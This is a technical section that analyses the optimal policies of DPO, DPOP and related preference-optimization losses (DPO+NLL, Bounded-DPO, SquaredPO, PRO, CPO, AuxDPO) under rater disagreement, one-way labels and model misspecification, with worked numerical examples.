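The gradient shows which way a loss moves a model at each step, and the policies that minimize the loss show where training can end. This section assumes unlimited labels, raters who sometimes disagree, and a model that can represent any set of probabilities. Except where a source is named, we derived the DPOP results below from its formula, not from a published analysis.

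### DPO's optimum when raters disagree

Take two responses to one prompt, $a$ and $b$, and let $p$ be the share of labels that favor $a$. DPO's average loss on this pair is

$$-p\,\log\sigma(r_a - r_b) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_b - r_a)$$

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) finds a single best margin by setting the derivative to zero: $r_a - r_b = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the fraction of labels that favor $a$. If 80% of labels favor $a$, the best margin is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Labeling errors shift this margin. If a tenth of the labels are flipped at random, only 74% favor $a$, and the best margin drops to 1.05.

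The margin gives one equation for two unknown probabilities. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, call the problem underspecified and point out that both probabilities can rise only until they sum to 1 but can fall towards zero indefinitely. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) shows the same underspecification by rewriting DPO's average loss as two terms that together have the same gradient as the original. One term raises the log-probability of responses that win more than half their comparisons and lowers that of the others, with weights that average to zero. The other discourages large margins. Adding the same constant to the log-probability of every compared response changes neither term.

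In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for the whole optimal policy. It multiplies each response's reference probability by $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$, where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the response's frequencies among chosen and rejected responses. The formula assumes that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, which isn't true of repeated votes on one pair, because $b$ is always rejected when $a$ is chosen. With $\beta = 1$, equal reference probabilities and an 80% preference for $a$, the formula would make $a$ 16 times as likely as $b$, but the correct ratio is 4.

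### Comparing the two losses

DPOP's average loss on the same pair is

$$-p\,\log\sigma\big(r_a - r_b - \lambda\max(0,-r_a)\big) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma\big(r_b - r_a - \lambda\max(0,-r_b)\big)$$

Neither penalty can be negative, and subtracting a positive number inside the log-sigmoid raises the loss. DPOP's loss is therefore at least as high as DPO's for every policy. The two losses are equal only when every response that is sometimes chosen has a reward of zero or more.

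Suppose that at least one of DPO's optimal policies meets this condition. At that policy, DPOP's loss equals DPO's minimum, which is the lowest it can be. So DPOP's optimal policies are exactly the DPO optima in which no response that raters sometimes chose is less likely than under the reference model. The margins are the same as in DPO, so the model still implies that 80% of raters prefer $a$.

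The condition also covers $b$ when raters disagree, because $b$ is sometimes chosen. The penalty then discourages lowering the probability of $b$, even though most raters prefer $a$.

### A third response that nobody compares

Let $\beta = 1$ and let the reference model give probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to $a$, $b$ and a third response. Raters compare only $a$ and $b$, and 80% of labels favor $a$. Since $a$ and $b$ start out equally likely, any policy that makes $a$ four times as likely as $b$ minimizes DPO's loss. Here are three of them:

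| Policy ($a$, $b$, third) | $r_a$ | $r_b$ | DPO loss | DPOP loss, $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.04, 0.01, 0.95 | −0.92 | −2.30 | 0.50 | 5.17 |
| 0.19, 0.05, 0.76 | 0.64 | −0.74 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

In the second row, the penalized margin is $1.39 - 5 \times 0.92 \approx -3.20$ when $a$ is chosen and $-1.39 - 5 \times 2.30 \approx -12.90$ when $b$ is chosen. The two losses are 3.24 and 12.90, and their weighted average is $0.8 \times 3.24 + 0.2 \times 12.90 \approx 5.17$. Only the first row minimizes DPOP's loss.

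DPOP sets a minimum probability for the chosen response here, but doesn't determine its exact value. Its optimal policies give $b$ a probability from 0.1 to just under 0.2, and $a$ four times as much. The added probability comes from the third response, which falls from 0.8 to 0.5 or less, though the labels contain no information about it. If the third response is the best of the three, the second policy in the table is better than any policy that minimizes DPOP's loss.

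The third row shows the policy DPO would reach in a very simple model, which applies a softmax to a separate adjustable score for each response. Each DPO update raises the score of $a$ and lowers that of $b$ by the same amount. Training stops when the softmax weight of $a$ has doubled and that of $b$ has halved. So DPO training may not find the second policy, even though the loss allows it. DPOP would still change the outcome in this model, because $b$ has fallen to half its reference probability and is chosen in a fifth of comparisons.

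This example also qualifies Pan and colleagues' theorem that a gradient step on DPO's loss leaves the probability of an uncompared response unchanged. In the softmax model, that response's score stays the same, but its probability drops from 0.80 to 0.76 because the combined probability of the other two rises.

### Two responses and nothing else

If there is no third response, any probability $a$ gains has to come from $b$. Let the reference probabilities both be 0.5, keep $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.8$, and write $u$ for the trained model's probability of $a$. The rewards are $r_a = \log 2u$ and $r_b = \log 2(1-u)$. The margin is $\log\frac{u}{1-u}$, so DPO's optimum is $u = 0.8$.

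Under DPOP, a policy with $u > 0.5$ has a negative $r_b$ and pays a penalty whenever $b$ is chosen. The average loss is

$$L(u) = -0.8\log u + 0.2\log\left(1 + \frac{u}{(1-u)\,\big(2(1-u)\big)^{\lambda}}\right)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$0.8\,(1-u) = 0.2\,(1+\lambda u)\,\frac{u}{u + (1-u)\big(2(1-u)\big)^{\lambda}}$$

For $\lambda = 1$, both sides are about 0.257 at $u = 0.678$. For $\lambda = 5$, both are about 0.39 at $u = 0.513$. The losses confirm these solutions:

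| Probability of $a$ | DPO loss | DPOP loss, $\lambda = 1$ | DPOP loss, $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.51 | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.692 |
| 0.68 | 0.536 | 0.601 | 0.915 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.658 | 1.373 |

In this case DPOP changes the estimated preferences. Although 80% of raters prefer $a$, a developer who estimated that share from the trained model's margin would get 68% with $\lambda = 1$ and 51% with $\lambda = 5$.

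A large enough $\lambda$ stops the model from learning at all. With two responses, DPOP moves probability to $a$ only if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > 1 + \lambda\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 5$ and a reference probability of 0.5, the odds must exceed 3.5 for the model to move away from 50-50, so more than 78% of labels must favor $a$. With $\lambda \geq 6$, the model stays at 50-50 even when 80% of labels favor $a$.

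This threshold doesn't depend on $\beta$, but the gap between the two methods' policies does. With the 80% preference for $a$ and the usual $\beta = 0.1$, DPO and the best policy under RLHF both assign $a$ a probability above 0.999999, while DPOP with $\lambda = 5$ assigns it only about 0.56.

### How much room real responses have

Whether DPOP keeps or distorts DPO's preferences depends on how much probability the uncompared responses can give up. Suppose that the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model with true rewards $R$, and that comparisons link all the compared responses to a prompt. Every one of them is then sometimes chosen, so even the worst has to stay at its reference probability or above. The others have to exceed theirs by a factor that grows with their lead over the worst. With $R_{\min}$ as the lowest reward among the compared responses, a suitable policy exists if

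$$\sum_{y \text{ compared}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(R(y) - R_{\min})/\beta} < 1$$

The sum is $0.1 \times 4 + 0.1 = 0.5$ in the three-response example and $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 = 2.5$ in the two-response example. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 turns the factor of 4 into $4^{10}$, about a million, so the three-response example then fails too.

A long response can become much likelier while taking almost no probability from other responses. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a reference probability of about $10^{-30}$, and making it a million times likelier raises that to only about $10^{-24}$. The conflict therefore mainly affects short answers, such as "yes" and "no" or the options in a multiple-choice question.

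It can also arise for long answers if the data cover every response the model might give. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which every possible response has some chance of being compared. If raters sometimes disagree about each pair, DPO has a single optimum, and there are no uncompared responses to take probability from. Any response that fell below its reference probability would then incur a penalty, and since probabilities sum to 1, only the reference model avoids every penalty. DPOP's optimum must therefore differ from DPO's unless raters are indifferent between all the responses.

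The policy that DPOP selects also depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, a single policy minimizes DPO's loss on every pair, so the mix of pairs doesn't matter. No single policy does this for DPOP's loss in the same setting, so more frequent pairs have more influence on the result. Training on unlimited samples from the reference model would approach this setting, but real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt and are usually far from it.

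### Labels that always go one way

With a single label per pair, $p$ is always 1 within the data, and the best margin is infinite.

Statisticians knew about this problem long before DPO. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the condition for a finite best estimate, which is that chains of wins must connect any two items in both directions. If $a$ beats $b$ in their only comparison and neither is compared with anything else, no chain leads from $b$ to $a$. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain that some estimated probabilities can then be exactly 0 or 1, and that the same can happen in versions of the model with ties.

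Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse DPO under the assumptions that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. DPO's loss then approaches its minimum when the rejected responses' total probability goes to zero and every chosen response keeps some probability, however small. The remaining probability can go to any response, including those that never appear in the data. A larger $\beta$ may slow the approach to such a policy but doesn't rule it out.

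DPOP has the same problem, as Cho and colleagues noted, and its penalty only means that the rejected response's log-ratio must fall further to reach the same loss. For example, if the chosen response's log-ratio is −4 and $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected response's log-ratio must fall to about −50 under DPO, and −70 under DPOP with $\lambda = 5$, to reach a loss of 0.01.

In practice, developers stop training long before the limit. Asadi and colleagues argue that early stopping leaves DPO underspecified, since many combinations of the two probabilities give the same loss. That is also true of DPOP. The combination the model reaches depends on the path of training, and so on the gradient overlap between responses.

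One-way labels do remove the conflict in the two-response example. If $b$ is never chosen, the penalty never protects it, and $a$ can take all the probability. This table gives the optimal probability of $a$ for different degrees of agreement, again with $\beta = 1$ and reference probabilities of 0.5:

| Share of labels favoring $a$ | DPO | DPOP, $\lambda = 1$ | DPOP, $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
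| 60% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 100% | approaches 1 | approaches 1 | approaches 1 |

A dataset with one label per pair corresponds to the last row, even if raters would have disagreed on many pairs. But a network treats similar prompts and responses alike, so if similar pairs have opposite labels, training may behave more like one of the earlier rows.

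### When the model can't express the true reward

So far we have assumed that the model can give any probability to any response. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates two sources of error in DPO: the logistic loss may have the wrong target, and the available policies may not be able to reach it. In the two-response example, DPOP's penalty moved the target. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study the second source in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

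A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't adjust each response's probability independently, and only some reward functions can be expressed as its implicit reward. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO with unlimited Bradley-Terry data finds the expressible reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. They measure closeness on each pair by KL divergence and weight each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the true reward is expressible, the weights don't matter. Otherwise the model is misspecified, and changing which pairs raters compare can change the policy DPO selects.

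They illustrate this with a bandit problem, in which there is no prompt and each response earns a fixed reward. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Raising the probability of the first response necessarily lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward.

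The data contain 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and only 5 for each of the other pairs. The first response usually beats the third, and a positive $\theta$ fits those 50 comparisons well. The table gives the reported results. IPO is a variant of DPO that replaces the log-sigmoid with the squared distance from a fixed margin, and AuxDPO is the method Gopalan and colleagues propose.

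| Method | Average reward | Second response (reward 2) | First response (reward 1) | Third response (reward 0) | $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| AuxDPO | 1.199 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| DPOP | 0.969 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| IPO | 0.969 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| DPO | 0.895 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

DPO makes the best response the least likely of the three. This is worse than ordinary likelihood displacement, in which the better response still becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The usual explanations do not account for this result, because the example assumes accurate preference frequencies and exact minimization of the loss, and the reference model gives every response a reasonable probability.

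DPOP makes the same mistake on a smaller scale. It scores higher than DPO because it moves less from the starting policy, not because it ranks the responses correctly. The penalty resists movement in either direction because all three responses are sometimes chosen. Gopalan and colleagues list a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$ for their language-model runs, and DPOP's formula with that weight and $\beta = 1$ reproduces the $\theta$ of 0.10. For any $\lambda$ above about 1.8, including the usual $\lambda = 5$, the formula's optimum is exactly $\theta = 0$, so the policy would lose no reward here but would also learn nothing.

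With better data, a policy that stayed at its starting point would miss out on higher reward. When each pair appears 10 times, DPO raises the average reward to 1.17 and AuxDPO to 1.20. Gopalan and colleagues don't report DPOP for this case, but its formula again keeps the policy at its starting point whenever $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.2.

### How AuxDPO changes the loss

AuxDPO gives each response in the data a trainable offset $\delta$, which is added to its implicit reward, so the margin becomes $r_w - r_l + \delta_w - \delta_l$. The offsets can account for preferences that the policy can't express. Without a constraint they could account for all of them, and the policy would have nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore requires that

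$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = 0$$

where the sum also runs over prompts if there are several. Under this condition, adding the offsets to the true reward wouldn't change the direction in which RLHF moves the policy when it starts from the reference model.

In the bandit, the three gradients at the start are 1, −1 and 0, so the constraint is simply that the first two offsets are equal. The true rewards then split neatly:

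$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-0.5,\,0.5,\,0) + (1.5,\,1.5,\,0)$$

The second part, the offset, accounts for the first response beating the third, so those 50 comparisons no longer push $\theta$ upward. The first part, which the policy can represent, gives $\theta = -0.5$, the value in the table.

The theory behind AuxDPO is an approximation that holds for large $\beta$, when the policy stays close to the reference model. The reported bandit results are consistent with $\beta = 1$, where the approximation is rough. At this $\beta$, the best policy of this form under the RLHF objective has $\theta \approx -1$ and an average reward of about 1.42. AuxDPO moves the policy only about halfway to this optimal $\theta$.

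For large language models, the AuxDPO implementation enforces the constraint only approximately, with a penalty computed on each batch. It also needs more memory than DPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

The language-model experiments do include DPOP, with $\lambda = 1$ instead of the usual 5. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often each gave the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one. AuxDPO improved on the starting model more than DPO and DPOP did in all twelve combinations of model, test set and training data. DPOP did better than DPO in eight.

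If DPO's errors come from misspecification due to a model's limited flexibility, AuxDPO should help most when developers train only a small part of the network. Gopalan and colleagues report that it did much better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter within it. But it often led when they trained all parameters too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from correcting misspecification. They also don't report whether chosen responses stayed above their reference probability under any of the methods.

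## Other ways to protect the chosen response

DPOP's penalty weakens when the rejected response is very unlikely, and it disappears once the chosen response is as likely as it is under the reference model. Other methods avoid one or both limits. Some add a term outside the log-sigmoid or cap the rejected response's contribution to the margin. Others start from the RLHF objective and change its KL penalty or add a constraint. Calculations below without a cited source follow from the published formulas.

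### A likelihood term outside the log-sigmoid

The simplest remedy is to train on the chosen response directly, as in supervised fine-tuning, while DPO runs. Pang, Adler and Liu each proposed this with colleagues in 2024. Cho and colleagues call the combination DPO+NLL, for negative log-likelihood, and write the loss on one pair as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

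The coefficient on $g_w$, the pull on the chosen response, is now $\beta\,\sigma(r_l - r_w) + \alpha$. The first part shrinks as the margin grows, as in DPO, but $\alpha$ stays constant. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, DPO's part can't exceed 0.1, so the likelihood term contributes at least ten times as much.

In a small step on one pair, the chosen response becomes less likely only if

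$$g_w \cdot g_l > \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta\,\sigma(r_l - r_w)}\right)\|g_w\|^2$$

The fraction plays the same role as $\lambda$ in DPOP. With $\alpha = 1$, it is 20 at the start of training and about 60 at a margin of 1.6, whereas $\lambda$ is usually set to 5. The fraction also applies to every pair, including those whose chosen response is already more likely than under the reference model.

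Unlike DPO, this loss determines how much total probability the compared responses should have. For a single pair, it reaches its minimum only when the chosen response has probability 1. In the earlier example, the reference model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to responses $a$, $b$ and a third that nobody compares, and 80% of raters prefer $a$. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy under DPO+NLL gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0. These probabilities match how often raters chose each response, and the third response gets none even if it was the best of the three. DPOP's optimal policies gave it up to half of the probability.

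Training the model to copy chosen responses can also weaken a preference. If $a$ and $b$ are the only responses, each with a reference probability of 0.5, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ makes $a$ almost certain. Adding the likelihood term with $\alpha = 1$ lowers the probability of $a$ to about 0.83, close to the 80% of comparisons in which raters chose it. DPOP with $\lambda = 5$ gave 0.56.

Cho and colleagues mainly object that the method is sensitive to $\alpha$. On their loss maps, values of 0.01 and 0.1 leave DPO's shape almost unchanged, a value of 1 gives the behavior they want, and a value of 10 drives the model far from the reference. The maps probably understate the effect of small values over a long training run. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the likelihood term starts out weaker than DPO's pull but is about 110 times stronger at a margin of 7, so a smaller $\alpha$ delays imitation of the chosen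 responses but doesn't prevent it.

In their deliberately harsh 100-epoch run with $\alpha = 1$, the KL divergence from the reference model reached 347, almost as high as DPO's. When asked to solve $X^2 + 3 = 12$, the model wrote an endless chain of fractions with 15 as the denominator.

Cal-DPO (Xiao et al., 2024) also adds a term outside the log-sigmoid, but uses it to calibrate the implicit rewards. This regression term pulls the chosen response's reward towards a positive target and the rejected response's reward towards a negative one. Unlike a likelihood term, it stops pulling when the reward reaches its target. Its drawback is that it uses the same targets for every pair, however strong or weak the preference.

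*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* warns that adding supervised or regression signals to DPO may compromise the original aim of alignment. This concern is most serious when both responses are poor, because the extra term then trains the model to produce a poor response.

### A cap on the rejected response's contribution

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can improve through a fall in the rejected response. It replaces that response's probability under the trained model with a mixture of the trained and reference models:

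$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \mu\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\mu)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x), \qquad 0 < \mu < 1$$

Let $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ be the two responses' probabilities divided by their reference probabilities. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_w - \beta\log(\mu\rho_l + 1 - \mu)\big)$$

Setting $\mu = 1$ gives DPO, and $\mu = 0$ removes the rejected response from the loss. For $\mu$ between these values, the second logarithm can't fall below $\log(1-\mu)$. So at $\beta = 0.1$ and the recommended $\mu = 0.5$, the rejected response can add at most 0.07 to the margin, even if its probability drops to zero. To reach a margin of 1.6, the chosen response's log-probability has to rise by at least 15.

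The cap leads to a lower bound on the chosen response's probability. The margin is zero when training begins. If the loss on the pair hasn't risen since then, the margin is still zero or more, so

$$\rho_w \;\geq\; \mu\rho_l + 1 - \mu \;\geq\; 1 - \mu$$

With $\mu = 0.5$, the chosen response keeps at least half of its reference probability, whereas DPOP sets no such minimum. The limit is tight for a long response because the log-probability can fall by at most 0.69.

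Cho and colleagues prove the bound for a dataset with a single pair and assume that every step lowers the loss. Real training lowers the average loss over many pairs, so the bound only weakly constrains any one of them. With two pairs, the average can stay at its starting value of 0.69 while one pair's loss is almost zero and the other's is 1.39. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the theorem then allows the second pair's chosen response to be about 118,000 times less likely than under the reference model, though this is an extreme case.

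Bounded-DPO's gradient gives a better reason to expect protection in a large batch. The push on the rejected response equals the pull on the chosen one multiplied by

$$\frac{\mu\rho_l}{\mu\rho_l + 1 - \mu}$$

This factor is $\mu$ at the start and approaches zero as the rejected response becomes unlikely. The method therefore stops pushing when, according to Mouiche and Bahi, further pushing does the most harm. Its protection also begins with the first step, while DPOP's begins only once the chosen response's probability falls.

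The pull behaves differently too. This table compares its size for four combinations of log-ratios, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | DPO | DPOP, $\lambda = 5$ | DPO+NLL, $\alpha = 1$ | Bounded-DPO, $\mu = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −10 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 1.02 | 0.034 |
| −4 | −20 | 0.017 | 0.36 | 1.02 | 0.058 |
| −4 | −100 | 0.000007 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 0.058 |
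| +40 | −40 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 1.00 | 0.0017 |

DPOP has the strongest pull of the three margin-based losses in the second row, but its pull almost vanishes in the third, where only the rejected response has changed. Bounded-DPO's pull is the same in both rows and fades only when the chosen response itself becomes much more likely, as in the last row. The likelihood term's pull doesn't fade in any of the rows.

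Because of the cap, Bounded-DPO has to learn mostly by raising the probability of chosen responses. Cho and colleagues prove that its loss on a single pair is lowest when the chosen response has probability 1, as with DPO+NLL, but Bounded-DPO moves toward that endpoint much more gently. In the 100-epoch run, it ended with a KL divergence of 177, the lowest of the four methods, and gave the correct answers of 3 and −3 to the algebra problem. The loss also fails the sum-to-one test, because the two preference probabilities for the worked pair are 0.42 and 0.13.

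Xie and colleagues proposed MinorDPO in 2024 as another attempt to weaken the penalty on rejected responses. Cho and colleagues include it only as a baseline in their benchmark tests.

### A different divergence in the RLHF objective

DPO inherits its log-ratios from the KL penalty in RLHF. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano and colleagues trace part of the displacement problem to that penalty and replace it. An f-divergence measures the distance between two distributions with a function $f$ that satisfies $f(1) = 0$:

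$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The KL divergence is the case $f(t) = t\log t$. Repeating DPO's derivation with another suitable $f$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{f} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(\rho_w) - \beta f'(\rho_l)\big)$$

For KL, $f'(t) = \log t + 1$. The 1 cancels in the difference, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss. Every loss in this family keeps the Bradley-Terry model because it applies the same function to both responses and takes the difference, so the two preference probabilities sum to 1.

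Pipano and colleagues give two tests for $f$. The first determines whether the derivation works. If $f'(t)$ has a limit as $t$ approaches zero, that limit must be $-\infty$. Otherwise RLHF's best policy may give some responses a probability of zero, and their rewards then can't be recovered from the policy. Earlier work also required $f$ to be convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, but Pipano and colleagues prove that this isn't necessary.

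The second test concerns displacement. It comes from an awkward fact about the loss: the same formula results if the divergence covers only the responses in the dataset. In that version of RLHF, the policy can move probability to any response outside the data without a penalty. Suppose a response in the data has reward $R$ and the best response outside it has reward $\hat{R} \geq R$. The best policy shifts probability from the first to the second until

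$$\beta f'(\rho) = R - \hat{R}$$

For KL this means $\log\rho = (R - \hat{R})/\beta - 1$. Even when the two rewards are equal, the response in the data ends at $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. If its reward is lower by 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, it ends at about 1/400 of its reference probability.

In general, if $f$ has its only minimum at $c \leq 1$, the response ends at or below $c$ times its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues therefore call $f$ "displacement-resistant" if its minimum is at 1 or above. They consider it a mild assumption that some unseen response has at least as high a reward, since a dataset usually contains only two responses per prompt.

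| Method | $f(t)$ | Minimum of $f$ | Term that replaces $\log\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $t\log t$ | 0.37 | $\log\rho$ |
| χPO | $\frac{1}{2}(t-1)^2 + t\log t$ | 0.57 | $\rho + \log\rho$ |
| SquaredPO | $\frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$ | 1 | $(\log\rho)/\rho$ |

χPO is an earlier method by Huang and colleagues, and SquaredPO is the new one.

The factor $1/e$ describes policies that DPO's loss permits, but training may not reach them. It is also a fall of only 1 in log-probability, far less than many measured falls. Passing the second test is necessary but not sufficient for preventing displacement. For SquaredPO, $c = 1$, so the theorem still allows the chosen response to end below its reference level. In the example with a reward shortfall of 0.5, it ends at about 27% of its reference probability, a much smaller fall than under KL.

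### How SquaredPO limits the fall

SquaredPO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log\rho_w}{\rho_w} - \beta\,\frac{\log\rho_l}{\rho_l}\right)$$

Pipano and colleagues describe it as DPO with an adaptive $\beta$, because each log-ratio now has the coefficient $\beta/\rho$. When a chosen response becomes less likely, its coefficient grows, so the loss penalizes further drops more heavily.

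But the same formula also applies to the rejected response, and that may matter more. At a log-ratio of −3, $(\log\rho)/\rho$ is about −60. If only the rejected response has fallen, this gives a margin of about 6 at $\beta = 0.1$, where the gradient weight is just 0.0025. DPO reaches the same margin only at a log-ratio of −60. SquaredPO therefore almost stops training on a pair after a small change, before pushing down the rejected response can make the chosen one much less likely.

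SquaredPO can step in a worse direction than DPO. If the chosen response is at its reference level and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −1, the push on the rejected response is 5.4 times as strong as the pull on the chosen one. Bending both rewards in DPOP caused the same problem. SquaredPO also can't repair a pair that has already moved a long way. For the worked pair, with log-ratios of −4 and −20, the margin is in the hundreds of millions and the loss is effectively zero.

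SquaredPO also limits how much more likely the chosen response can become. The function $(\log\rho)/\rho$ peaks at $\rho = e$, so once a chosen response is more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, the loss pushes its probability back down. This threshold is a gain of only 1 in log-probability for the entire response, so SquaredPO is a poor choice for developers who want a model to learn expert solutions that it rarely produces.

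The experiments are consistent with SquaredPO keeping the model near its starting point. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs, with $\beta = 0.01$. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With a smaller Qwen2 model and the UltraFeedback data, the shares were 35.6% under DPO and 1.6% under SquaredPO.

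They also asked GPT-4 to compare each trained model's summaries with the starting model's. The table shows how often the trained model won:

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

Unlike DPO, SquaredPO didn't deteriorate badly with longer training. But its summaries were never much better than the starting model's, so the result is evidence more of stability than of learning. After one epoch, SquaredPO and DPO scored almost the same on two general benchmarks. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, which may have hurt its results.

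### Extending the regularizer to unseen responses

*Proximalized Preference Optimization* (PRO) keeps DPO's log-ratios but extends its regularizer, the part of the loss that discourages large margins, to more responses. Ordinary DPO applies the regularizer only to the responses in the data. PRO also applies it to all the unseen responses, which it treats as one "hyper response". The hyper response's probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labeled responses, so computing it takes no extra sampling.

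If a best policy exists, it multiplies the hyper response's reference probability by some constant $C$. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* proves that responses with a positive preference score end above $C$ times their reference probability and those with a negative score end below it. For a dataset with a single pair, the chosen response therefore becomes more likely than under the reference model. If $C$ is 1 or more, this follows directly from the chosen response ending above $C$ times its reference probability. If $C$ is less than 1, the rejected and unseen responses all lose probability, so the chosen response must gain it.

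For example, suppose the reference probabilities are 0.1 for the chosen response, 0.1 for the rejected one and 0.8 for everything else, with $\beta = 1$. If the regularizer weights the three equally and has an overall strength of 2, the best policy is about 0.22, 0.04 and 0.74. Both the margin and the level are finite, even though the chosen response always wins under the only label. The strength must exceed 1.125 in this example, because below that the margin grows without limit and no best policy exists.

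PRO's guarantee fixes only the total probability of the unseen responses. The loss doesn't depend on how that total is divided between good and bad ones.

### A constraint on the order of the two responses

Yang and colleagues, in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, leave the KL penalty alone and add a term to the RLHF objective. Let $\delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi(y_l \mid x)$, which is positive when the model gives the chosen response the higher raw probability. Their method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), starts from

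$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_\pi]$$

where $R$ is the true reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the new term. Take a prompt with one pair, and write $r(y)$ for the implicit reward of any response $y$. Setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero gives

$$R(x,y) - r(y) + \frac{c(y)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \text{constant}$$

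with $c = \gamma$ for the chosen response, $-\gamma$ for the rejected one and 0 for all others. Subtracting the rejected response's equation from the chosen one's removes the constant:

$$R_w - R_l = r_w - r_l - \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry model places the constraint's contribution inside the log-sigmoid, where DPOP has its penalty. Yang and colleagues then replace $\pi$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the last term so that it stays fixed during training:

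$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(r_w - r_l - \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

That replacement makes CPO quite different from DPOP. The extra term is now a constant for each pair, like the offsets in ODPO, so the chosen response becomes less likely under exactly the same condition as in DPO. If the term still used the trained model's probabilities, it would itself push up the probability of the chosen response, but also that of the rejected one.

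The formula also has a scale problem. If each token in a 100-token response has probability one half, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}} \approx 10^{30}$. With the recommended $\gamma = 0.25$, the gradient weight would then stay at 1 throughout training. Increasing $\gamma$ from 0.15 to 0.20 would make no difference at this scale, yet the reported win rate rises from 21% to 27%. The experiments therefore probably used a smaller quantity, such as probabilities averaged over tokens.

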